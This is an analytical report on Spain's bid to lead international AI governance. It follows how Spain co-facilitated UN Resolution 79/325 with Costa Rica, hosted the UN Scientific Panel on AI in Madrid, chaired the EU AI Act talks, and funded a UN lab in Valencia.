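# Spain's bid to lead international AI governance by hosting the UN scientific panel on AI

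## The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and what a host country does

On 22 April 2026 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, opened the first in-person meeting of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) in the lower house of parliament in Madrid. The Panel is a 40-member United Nations body of experts that assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence (AI). Spain had also helped to write the Panel's rules, and Sánchez's government presented this work and its role as host as proof that the country helps to design how the world governs AI. The strength of that claim depends on what the Panel can do and what a host gets to decide.

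### From the Global Digital Compact to Madrid

The Panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel describes the Compact as the first universal agreement between governments on digital cooperation and AI governance. In the Compact, states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. Both ideas came from a temporary advisory group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023.

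The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it did not settle who would sit on the Panel, who would choose them, or what the Global Dialogue would produce. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, settled those questions on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica steered the talks and drafted the text as co-facilitators, at the request of the Assembly's president.

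Several institutions have confused the dates. IE University, a private university that hosted some of the members in Madrid, dated the Panel's creation to February 2026, which is when the Assembly appointed its members. The prime minister's office, La Moncloa, called the Madrid session the Panel's "first meeting" in *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), although the members had already met online seven weeks earlier.

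| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| 25 September to 31 October 2025 | Candidates apply for seats on the Panel |
| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the 40 members |
| 3 March 2026 | The Panel first meets, online, and elects its co-chairs |
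| April 2026 | The Panel first meets in person, in Madrid |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6 and 7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue first meets, in Geneva |

### Who sits on the Panel

Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. The first terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Secretary-General must publish an open call with criteria and then recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Governments can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration", but no government can appoint a member by itself. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the first round, or about 65 for each place. The Assembly approved the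 list, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The Secretary-General has to weigh expertise, a mix of disciplines, gender and geography, and include candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and no UN employee may serve. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists members of 37 nationalities, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

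The panel's 40 experts include one Spaniard, Román Orús, a physicist who co-founded the company Multiverse Computing. Spain's digital ministry announced his appointment in a press release, *El español Román Orús, designado por Naciones Unidas miembro del Panel Científico* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), and counted it towards Spain's "leadership" in global AI governance. The press release also explained that the experts act independently of governments. That weakens the leadership claim, because if Orús follows the rules, his seat gives Madrid prestige but no say.

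The limit on affiliations matters because a good number of members work for companies that build or sell AI, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Russia's Sberbank. Under the resolution, candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, including financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them. The resolution has no clause on who checks the declarations, whether the public may read them, or when a member should stay out of a discussion. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pressed this point in July in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, after finding no members' declarations in the Panel's first report. Dignum sat on the advisory group that first proposed the Panel, so the criticism is not hostile to it. The European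 Union's delegate had already asked the co-chairs in June how they manage conflicts in practice.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may add up to three vice-chairs. On 3 March they chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

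The Panel's main duty is to write one report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and synthesise existing research, so the Panel runs no experiments of its own. The Panel can also write shorter briefs on single themes, and its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate excludes military AI.

Delegates have questioned how far the Panel's "non-prescriptive" mandate lets it go in recommending action. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records that when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, Uruguay's delegate asked on behalf of the developing countries' bloc whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The EU's delegate asked how the Panel would tell governments that the evidence warrants action without exceeding its mandate. Read strictly, the mandate allows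 the Panel to describe a problem and compare the evidence on possible remedies, but leaves the choice of remedy to governments.

### One finding on its way to governments

The Panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. The Panel took these numbers from "recent estimates" rather than measuring them itself. Sánchez (2026), in *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain*, had used a very similar figure, 74% of global AI computing capacity, ten weeks before the report came out. The Panel adds the judgement of 40 scientists from rival countries that the estimate is good enough to put in front of governments.

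Bengio told the Assembly that seven working groups drafted the material. Any member could read another group's drafts and sit in on its meetings. The whole Panel met online every week, and a small editorial group handled urgent decisions between those meetings. The members then put their names to the report as a "broad consensus", which does not require anyone to agree with every line.

The Panel then presents the figure at the Global Dialogue. Under Resolution 79/325, the Dialogue takes place every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN meeting. It includes a presentation of the Panel's report, a segment for ministers and other senior officials, and thematic discussions. Companies, academics and campaign groups take part alongside governments. The programme for the opening morning in Geneva, in UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene*, scheduled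 an hour for the Panel, followed by two hours for government statements. Ministers who hear that one country holds three quarters of the computing power can quote the figure, dispute it or ignore it in their statements.

Afterwards the two co-chairs of the Global Dialogue write a summary. The Assembly's president appoints these co-chairs, who are not the Panel's co-chairs. For 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the 2026 summary noted calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, particularly for developing countries. These calls now accompany a statistic about concentration, but they did not originate with the Panel. Uruguay's delegate had asked for financing and technology transfer in June, before the Panel's report existed.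 The summary binds nobody, since the co-chairs draft it and the resolution does not require governments to agree to its wording.

The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will serve only as an input to a later review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Global Dialogue continue. If the Assembly turned the common understandings into a resolution, it would still be a recommendation, because the UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to legislate for its members.

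Any action is therefore left to national governments. Guterres told them "do not wait" when the Panel launched its report, according to UN News (2026), but a Secretary-General can only urge them to act. Resolution 79/325 does not oblige governments to respond to the Panel's findings or act on them. The 75% figure would acquire legal force only if a parliament, or a body with lawmaking powers such as the European Union, passed a law based on it.

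The body most like the AI Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has summarised climate research for governments since 1988. Both review other people's studies and avoid prescribing policy. But governments approve the climate panel's Summary for Policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues regard as its most serious independence problem. They found it unclear whether the AI Panel would face similar filtering. The formal position, according to the United Nations FAQ, is that the AI Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This probably makes its report easier for governments to disown, because they have not negotiated and accepted the wording as they do with the climate summary. The climate panel also has a stronger system for handling conflicts of interest, in which a standing committee reviews confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues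 want the AI Panel to set up such a committee and publish its members' declarations.

### What a host provides and what it controls

Resolution 79/325 has no clause on hosting the Panel's meetings. It asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", meaning without new money, and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and publicly. Such an arrangement relies on willing donors for expenses like flying 40 people from five continents to one city, and Spain volunteered.

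Four people were central to the Spanish effort. Sánchez, a Socialist, publicly backed it in his speeches. José Manuel Albares, the foreign minister, and Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, attended the Madrid opening. Héctor Gómez, Spain's ambassador to the UN in New York, co-facilitated the resolution.

Spain's most visible contribution was the venue, the Constitutional Room of the Congress of Deputies. It also supplied money or services. In its report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, for "financial and in-kind contributions" without which it could not have done its work. The acknowledgement gives no amounts, so it doesn't show what hosting in Madrid cost or how Spain's share compares with the others. Spain has publicly stated a figure of 3 million euros for a separate project, the AI Governance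 for Humanity Lab in Valencia (the Valencia lab), which it runs jointly with the UN.

The Madrid meeting seems to have been worthwhile. In its first months, the Panel met online more than 60 times and in person only once, for three days. Bengio told the Assembly that the Madrid discussions on the report's structure and scope were crucial, and that the editorial group came out of them. He was also asking governments to fund more such meetings, so he had a reason to praise this one, but the editorial group is a concrete result.

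In return, a host gets a platform and a chance for its institutions to meet the panel's members. Sánchez spoke to the members about the power of a few American companies and said of governments like his own, "We also want to be involved in designing its architecture." IE University held a working dinner where its faculty asked the members about risk, public trust and innovation.

None of this gives Spain control over the Panel. The General Assembly appointed all 40 members two months before they arrived in Madrid. Guterres told the members at their online meeting in March that they would set their own priorities and working methods (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), and Bengio says the Panel as a whole picked the themes of its seven working groups. Each member has the legal status of a UN "expert on mission" and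 has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The UN staff who support the Panel may not direct its scientific work either.

Rules of this kind stop a host from giving orders, but they do less to prevent gratitude or a reluctance to annoy those who pay for the Panel's meetings. Tucker and colleagues observe that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence, and that the report discloses neither the sums nor any conditions attached. They add that this is not evidence of capture, and propose a common fund so that no single government's money pays for an identifiable piece of the Panel's work. A meeting in one donor's parliament is clearly an identifiable contribution. Spain had a more direct way to shape the Panel before it had any members, when Gómez was helping to draft the rules that now limit hosts' influence.

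## Spain negotiates the UN resolution, 2023 to August 2025

Spain took on its UN drafting role a year after chairing the final talks on the EU AI Act. After that deal, Spanish officials could fairly claim to know how to get governments with opposed interests to agree on a text about AI.

### The EU AI Act under Spain's chairmanship

In the second half of 2023, Spain chaired the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states negotiate laws and the chair rotates every six months. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the governments had agreed on their version in December 2022 under a Czech chair, and the European Parliament had voted for a stricter one in June 2023. Spain had to get the governments and the Parliament to agree on a single text.

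EU institutions negotiate laws in closed three-way meetings called trilogues. The Council's chair speaks for all the governments but can offer only what they have authorised, so the chair must take every sizeable concession back to their ambassadors in Brussels. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led for the Council in the last trilogue on the AI Act, which started on 6 December 2023 and ended late on 8 December.

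Facial recognition was one of the hardest subjects. Parliament wanted to forbid police from scanning faces live in public places, and the governments wanted to allow it in some cases. The compromise bans this except for a few purposes, such as finding a trafficking victim, stopping a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first.

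The other big dispute concerned general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that build them. In November France, Germany and Italy backed codes of conduct instead, which split the governments Artigas was supposed to represent. The negotiators settled on two levels of duty. Developers must generally document their models, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

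Spain had a modest influence on these compromises. On facial recognition, Artigas was defending a position that the governments had agreed a year earlier, and any chair would have made the same demands. Spain had more room to shape the rules on general-purpose models, because the governments disagreed among themselves. But the Commission helped with that compromise, and binding duties survived largely because Parliament would not drop them. Spain contributed most to the timing. If the talks had failed in December, the file would have passed to Belgium, the next chair, with little time left for a vote before the European elections in June 2024. Belgium still had to steer the finished text through final approval, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

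### Artigas and the UN advisory body

During the December talks, Artigas was also co-chair of the 39-member advisory body that Guterres had convened that October. She shared the role with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The members served in a personal capacity. Artigas left the Spanish government at the end of 2023, so she held no Spanish office for most of the body's existence.

The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. In the Spanish edition, the United Nations' *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad* (2024), the members examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. The members of the G7 group of rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven. Spain does not belong to the G7, which may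 be one reason Madrid put its effort into the UN, where a country of its size can get to write the text.

The first recommendation in the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI was an independent scientific panel of volunteer experts. The panel would publish a yearly report, quarterly research digests and extra reports when new risks appeared. The body also proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a global fund for AI, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate these efforts. The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted a few days after the report came out, included both the panel and the dialogue. Diplomats had already been negotiating the Compact for months, in talks led by Sweden and Zambia, so the body's interim report of December 2023 probably influenced them more than the final one.

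Having a Spanish co-chair on this body gave Madrid useful publicity, but it is weak evidence that Spain wrote the body's recommendations. The members stated that their report reflected a majority consensus and that none of them had to endorse every point, so no one can tell from their statement whether a particular recommendation came from Artigas, let alone from her former government.

### From the appointment to the zero draft

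On 8 November 2024 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, appointed Gómez and Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador, to turn the Compact's two short clauses on the panel and the dialogue into rules. Spain's Foreign Ministry gave no reason for Yang's choice in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025). The AI Act may have helped, but this is only a reasonable guess.

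As co-facilitators, Chan and Gómez had no extra vote, and their power came from drafting the text. The two ambassadors chaired the meetings, set the calendar, decided which objections to write into the next version, and chose when to declare the negotiations over. But they wanted a text that no government would put to a vote, which gave each large group of states something close to a veto. Several times, they had to remove a clause that the developing countries or the Europeans could not accept.

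Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) invited all member states to a first consultation on 17 January 2025. There the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of 134 developing countries that speaks jointly with China, asked for a Global Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation". On 19 February the bloc proposed modelling the Panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a bureau to lead the work, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The bloc also wanted the Panel to be able to commission new studies where research on developing countries was limited.

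Oweke negotiated for the developing countries' bloc before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, along with more influence over nominations, but the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed much more readily that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies.

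Chan and Gómez first hinted at their own preferences on 28 February, in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised what they had heard and which they warned was not necessarily draft language. The paper included no plenary of governments. A selection committee would oversee an open nomination process, and the Panel would scan for new developments, give early warnings and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. On 14 March the Group of 77 "strongly" rejected the selection committee, arguing that states should elect the bureau themselves.

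Five days later the ambassadors published the first full text, or zero draft. It dropped the selection committee and divided the Panel into two committees. An Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, would define the research areas, set up the working groups and oversee everything the Panel published. An Advisory Committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly with equal numbers of seats for each regional group, would "contribute". This reads like a compromise in which governments would get their election, but only for the committee with less to do.

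### Five revisions and a missed deadline

Delegates worked through the zero draft paragraph by paragraph in five readings between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*. The first revision, dated 15 May, replaced the two-committee structure with a single Panel of 40, as CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes. A separate appointment committee of 20 people would choose the Panel's members. States would elect half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would name the other half.

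The first revision also proposed a new permanent organ, the Plenary on AI. It would sit under the General Assembly, meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and give it "input". No other draft came as close to the climate-panel model that the developing countries had asked for in February. After three more readings in late May, Chan and Gómez removed both the Plenary and the appointment committee in a second revision, issued on 4 June, 20 days after the first.

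The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), introduced the appointment method that negotiators kept. The Secretary-General would propose a "closed list" of 40 names for the 40 seats, and the General Assembly would appoint them. Governments could therefore accept or refuse the list but could not choose between candidates. The revision also replaced the Plenary with one conversation a year between governments and the Panel in the General Assembly. According to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by Global Partners Digital, a campaign group that followed the talks, the Group of 77 and China had declared by mid-June that they could not support the draft.

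The ambassadors answered with concessions on development. In the United Nations' third revision, of 24 June, they added a paragraph on helping countries to build AI skills and capacity. They put access to computing power, open-source software and open AI models on the agenda of the Global Dialogue, and allowed the Panel to appear before the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once. They also promised a separate negotiated resolution on AI governance before the review of the Compact in 2027. The developing countries had been asking since February for the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared frameworks, and this promise brought the text closer to their position.

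In the fourth revision, on 17 July, Chan and Gómez dropped the promised resolution too, replacing it with a negotiated "declaration" that companies and campaign groups could endorse as well. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) identifies the resolution as a contentious point but doesn't name its opponents.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent this version out as the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. They were trying to finish, and the short deadline left governments little time to reopen old arguments. Yet a fifth revision followed on 1 August, according to *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog that reproduces what seems to be the UN's own list of documents. Each earlier revision on the list comes with a letter from the co-facilitators,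 but the fifth has none, so it is unclear from the list who wanted more changes or whether anyone formally broke the silence.

In July's fourth revision, the ambassadors deleted the promise of "due consideration" for candidates nominated by states. They also replaced the limit of two members per nationality with a limit of two per affiliation, which would have let a country with many AI experts take more than two seats if those experts worked for different employers. The text that the UN General Assembly adopted in August restored the promise and applied the limit to both nationality and affiliation.

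Meanwhile, the declaration was scaled back. Governments would now hold "consultations" to reach common understandings, and the clause inviting companies and campaign groups to endorse the result was removed. CADE calls this the most significant change from the fourth revision.

Together, these edits look like a trade. When the Assembly met on 26 August, the Group of 77 listed among its priorities a meaningful part in nominations and a clear outcome for the Dialogue. Since July, the text had moved closer to the group's position on nominations and further from its position on the outcome. The group joined the consensus but warned against mistaking its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on core priorities.

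Yang, rather than Spain or Costa Rica, formally submitted the draft, according to UN General Assembly records. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, which at the UN means that no government asked for a vote, not that all 193 actively supported it. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the result and stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* that Iran insisted that states must keep control over the choice of experts. The United States let the resolution pass but demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members six months later.

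### What changed between March and August

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents business, commented on the zero draft paragraph by paragraph and reproduced its operative text. The resolution kept few of the mechanisms in that text.

| Point | Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Final text, 26 August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size and structure | Expert Committee of 20 and Advisory Committee of 40 | One Panel of 40 |
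| Choice of members | Secretary-General appoints the experts; Assembly elects the advisers | Secretary-General recommends all 40; Assembly appoints them |
| Choice of co-chairs | Secretary-General | The Panel's members |
| Research | Analysis, including of capacity gaps and "model biases" | Synthesis and analysis of existing research |
| Military AI | No exclusion in the operative paragraphs | Outside the remit of both bodies |
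| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure at nomination | Disclosure at nomination and throughout the term |
| Secretariat | New secretariat drawing on three named UN bodies | Support from across the UN "within existing resources" |
| Outside money | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions, made public |
| Place of the Dialogue | New York in 2025, Geneva in 2026, then open to offers from states | Geneva and New York in turn |

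The final text on research is close to what business wanted. The ICC asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research, and proposed deleting "model biases", a phrase whose meaning it questioned. The final text limits the Panel to existing research and does not mention biases. The developing countries had wanted a Panel able to commission studies. This does not prove that the ICC influenced the text, since governments negotiated it and some may have held the same view.

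The final mandate also omits "capabilities", which the zero draft had listed with opportunities, risks and impacts. Chan and Gómez removed it, which returned the text to the Compact's three headings. The change probably has little practical effect, because a panel can hardly assess a system's risks without examining what the system can do.

The ambassadors broadened the exclusion of military AI with each draft. In early June they only recalled that the Compact dealt with the "non-military domain". By late June they had written that the resolution did not cover military development or use, and in July they extended the limit to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. It is unclear who pushed for this. The Group of 77 did not ask for it in its statements from January, February, March and August. The closest it came was in March, when it asked that both bodies stay focused on sustainable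 development. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses and could therefore escape scrutiny. The final wording leaves the Panel to decide how to treat such systems, for example a surveillance tool that both a police force and an army buy.

The argument over the secretariat was partly about rivalry inside the UN. Chan and Gómez's zero draft had named three supporting bodies: the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, its telecommunications agency and its education and science agency. According to Oweke, UN entities compete for mandates as donor money shrinks, and some lobby governments to strengthen their position. Member states did not want to entrust the Panel to the digital office, so they turned to a working group of the many UN bodies that deal with AI. They intended the UN to provide administrative and logistical help, with no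 say over the content of reports.

The second revision added the phrase "within existing resources", which left the Panel reliant on donors. The requirement to publish voluntary contributions, added three weeks later, matches the Group of 77's demand in March for full transparency on funding.

In the zero draft, the two ambassadors invited states to offer to host future Dialogues. The Group of 77 had already argued that moving the event to a different place each year would make it harder for developing countries to take part. The invitation was gone by June, which affected Spain in particular, and later that month the ambassadors fixed the rotation between Geneva and New York, where the UN has its main offices. A government that wanted to host part of the new system could no longer bid for the Dialogue, but it could still offer space to the Panel.

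### Civil society's objections

Seven campaign and legal organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, and three individual researchers wrote to Chan and Gómez on 4 April, two weeks after the zero draft appeared. Their joint letter, Derechos Digitales' *Written follow-up from 2 April 2025 UN stakeholder consultation* (2025), is the fullest early criticism of the text. They welcomed the annual report and the promise to publish in all UN languages, but found the rest too vague and too centred on governments.

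They mainly feared that the Advisory Committee, elected by states, could "mediate or neutralise" what the experts wrote. They wanted safeguards against capture by companies as well as governments, and asked that members disclose their interests throughout their terms, not only when nominated. They did fairly well on these points. The Advisory Committee was dropped in May. In early June Chan and Gómez wrote that candidates were "encouraged" to make continuing disclosures, and three weeks later they made them mandatory.

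The signatories had less success with appointments. Global Partners Digital, one of the signatories, considered the first revision's independent appointment committee an important improvement. It called the second revision "a clear regression" because that draft handed the decision back to states. The final text keeps the second revision's method. I think the group's criticism is somewhat too strong, because the Secretary-General draws up the list and the Assembly cannot pick names from it, but an independent committee would have given governments less influence over the choice.

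The signatories and the ICC both objected to describing the Dialogue as "intergovernmental" and also open to everyone. The final text instead used the Compact's plainer wording, "Governments and all relevant stakeholders". The signatories also opposed New York as the first venue, citing risks for activists from developing countries, and suggested Geneva. The first full Dialogue went to Geneva, although the launch event in September 2025 stayed in New York. The signatories had also argued that governments should not use the Dialogue to negotiate outcomes among themselves. The final text goes mildly against this by including consultations on common understandings.

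The text on human rights changed least. The signatories complained that the zero draft mentioned human rights only once, in a paragraph on the Dialogue, and the same is true of the final resolution. It does not mention the UN's human rights office, which the signatories wanted involved, or reserve a role for civil society in either body. It also omits the promise, which they had praised, to publish in all UN languages.

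Campaigners and Spain's ambassador disagree about how open the process was. Rahimi-Midani complains that people outside government received only two invitations in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. Gómez, in Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, describes open virtual sessions for "everybody who wanted to participate", including companies such as Google and Microsoft. The UN's timeline lists two stakeholder meetings, on 18 February and 2 April, which matches Rahimi-Midani's count, although organisations could also send written comments for three weeks in February. Both meetings took place before the first revision, so outsiders could comment on the structure that Chan and Gómez abandoned but had no scheduled session on its replacement.

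Oweke later criticized the same weakness as the April letter, but from the government side. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they adopted "a vague resolution out of political expediency" and left 40 scientists to write their own rules of procedure. In the climate panel, a plenary of governments does this. The vague resolution also gave the Panel more freedom than a detailed text would have.

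### Spain's share and Costa Rica's

Chan and Gómez signed their letters to member states together, and the Group of 77 thanked both countries in the same sentence. No clause in the successive drafts is marked as Spanish or Costa Rican. The sensible starting point is therefore to credit Spain and Costa Rica equally.

Chan had the stronger record as a multilateral negotiator. UNA-NYC's *Ambassador Maritza Chan* credits her with 25 years of senior diplomatic experience and calls her a prominent advocate of rules for AI. In June 2024 she presided over a UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms that ended in a consensus document, and during the AI talks she also chaired the Assembly's committee on disarmament. Gómez came from party politics, where he had been the Socialists' spokesman in Congress. He was also Spain's industry minister for much of 2023, and this background gave him a closer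 connection to Sánchez than most ambassadors have.

Pairing Costa Rica with Spain probably mattered more than either ambassador's background. Costa Rica belongs to the Group of 77 and Spain to the EU, so each ambassador had access to one of the two camps that disagreed about government control. Developing countries would have seen a text from Spain alone as European, especially after the zero draft gave the real work to experts whom no government elected.

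Spain's Foreign Ministry called the leadership of both ambassadors key to the consensus in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), which is a fair division of credit. World leaders had already committed to a panel and a dialogue, so some version of both would very likely have come about under another pair of ambassadors. Chan and Gómez put forward designs in February, March and May for choosing members, and all of them failed. Their achievement was to keep rewriting the text until a bloc of 134 countries that had refused it in June could accept it in August, without losing the Europeans or provoking the United States into calling a vote. Spain deserves half the credit for that, more for brokering the agreement than for designing it.

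## Spain offers to host, September 2025 to March 2026

On 25 September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, Sánchez proposed Spain as host of the Panel's first meeting. He made the offer at the New York meeting that launched the Global Dialogue, according to the transcript in La Moncloa's *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez* (2025). The Panel's 40 members had not yet been chosen, and Guterres opened the call for candidates that same day.

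The offer also put Spain on one side of a dispute over the role of international bodies in governing AI. A day earlier, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Sánchez did not mention the United States, but he argued that attacks on multilateralism were a reason to defend it and called the UN the legitimate place to reach agreement on AI.

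He then listed what Spain had already contributed. It had co-facilitated the resolution with Costa Rica, given the UN 3 million euros, and backed Valencia as the seat of a UN lab. (The official transcript calls it the "EU for Humanity Lab", presumably a mishearing of "AI".)

Two of his other claims were generous to Spain. He called it the first EU country to place itself at the centre of the UN's debate on AI, although Sweden had co-led the talks on the Global Digital Compact. He also described Resolution 79/325 as the first major consensus resolution on the global governance of AI. The Assembly had already adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote in March 2024, though it set up no institutions.

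### What the 3 million euros pays for

The 3 million euros and the Valencia lab, which Sánchez presented as two contributions, are largely the same one. The cabinet approved the money on 6 May 2025 as a voluntary contribution to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which would use it to open a unit in Valencia. According to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025), the unit would research AI standards and policies, classify risks, and support the secretariats of the UN's new AI initiatives for two years. That works out at about 1.5 million euros a year. The announcement does not break the sum down into salaries, premises and events.

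A year later the government described the money more loosely. La Moncloa's *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026) describes the 3 million euros as a pledge to support "these initiatives", meaning the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Under the 2025 announcement, the Panel would benefit only as far as the staff in Valencia worked for it, but the later wording could easily lead a reader to conclude that the Panel itself received 3 million euros. It is unclear whether any of the money went towards the Madrid meeting.

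López signed the contribution on 13 May 2025 with Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy who heads ODET. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service called it the most ambitious voluntary contribution any country had ever made to the UN on AI governance (*Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division*, 2025). That may well be true, but there were few contributions to compare it with in May 2025, when neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue existed. Britain had put 100 million pounds into its own AI safety taskforce two years earlier.

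The date of the signing was also awkward because it came a day after delegates in New York finished reading the zero draft, which gave ODET a part in supporting the Panel. Spain's ambassador was supposed to be steering those talks impartially while his government was funding one of the offices competing for the work. Nothing suggests that the payment influenced the text. If it was meant to help ODET, it failed, because member states went on to share the task across the UN system. That change may partly explain why the Valencia unit later emphasised research and networking over secretariat work.

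The government also had a domestic motive. Floods in October 2024 had killed more than 220 people in the province of Valencia, and the ministry presented the UN office as part of the region's recovery. A small policy unit can do little to help flooded towns recover, but the argument helps explain why the money went to Valencia rather than Madrid.

### The Valencia lab

The lab operates with Spain's contribution and under ODET's existing mandate to bring governments, companies and others together to discuss digital policy. Resolution 79/325 did not create it, and the Spanish cabinet had approved the money 16 weeks before the General Assembly adopted the resolution. The lab can fairly be called a joint project in its funding and location, but the UN runs it. UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) describes the lab as "a UN initiative anchored in ODET", established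 with Spain's support.

The unit's location seems to have changed. In May 2025 the ministry planned to put it in the Valencia offices of UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects for other bodies. A year later, La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026) listed its seat as Quart de Poblet, a town on the edge of Valencia where the UN runs a large communications centre. The launch took place there on 28 May 2026, eight months after Sánchez told the Assembly about the lab.

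The lab's head, Ana García Robles, is a Spanish telecommunications engineer who had spent almost a decade as secretary general of the Big Data Value Association, a European partnership between companies and public bodies that promotes the data economy. At an event the ministry organised in April, she warned that developing countries might get a formal place in AI governance without real influence over it. Neither Spain nor the UN gave the size of her team when they announced her appointment and the launch.

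UN ODET lists three areas of work for the lab: building networks, comparing national AI policies, and trying out new tools for cooperation. The first two projects are narrower. One is about "interoperability", or making different countries' rules fit together. For instance, a company that has tested a medical AI system for the European market may have to repeat the work elsewhere if another government defines risk differently or requires other evidence. The other is about how companies put AI governance frameworks into practice.

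Spanish officials described the lab in grander terms than UN ODET did. At the launch, La Moncloa called it a "global coordinating body" whose reports would feed into the decisions of the General Assembly. In the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Encuentro de coordinación con la responsable del Laboratorio de Gobernanza* (2026), Pilar Bernabé, the central government's delegate in the region, predicted that Valencia would be the world epicentre of the debate on governing AI. UN ODET promised only "analytical contributions" to the Global Dialogue, and added that they would reflect the views of the experts who wrote them, not necessarily those of the UN. The lab has no power to coordinate governments, though they can use its papers if they find them helpful.

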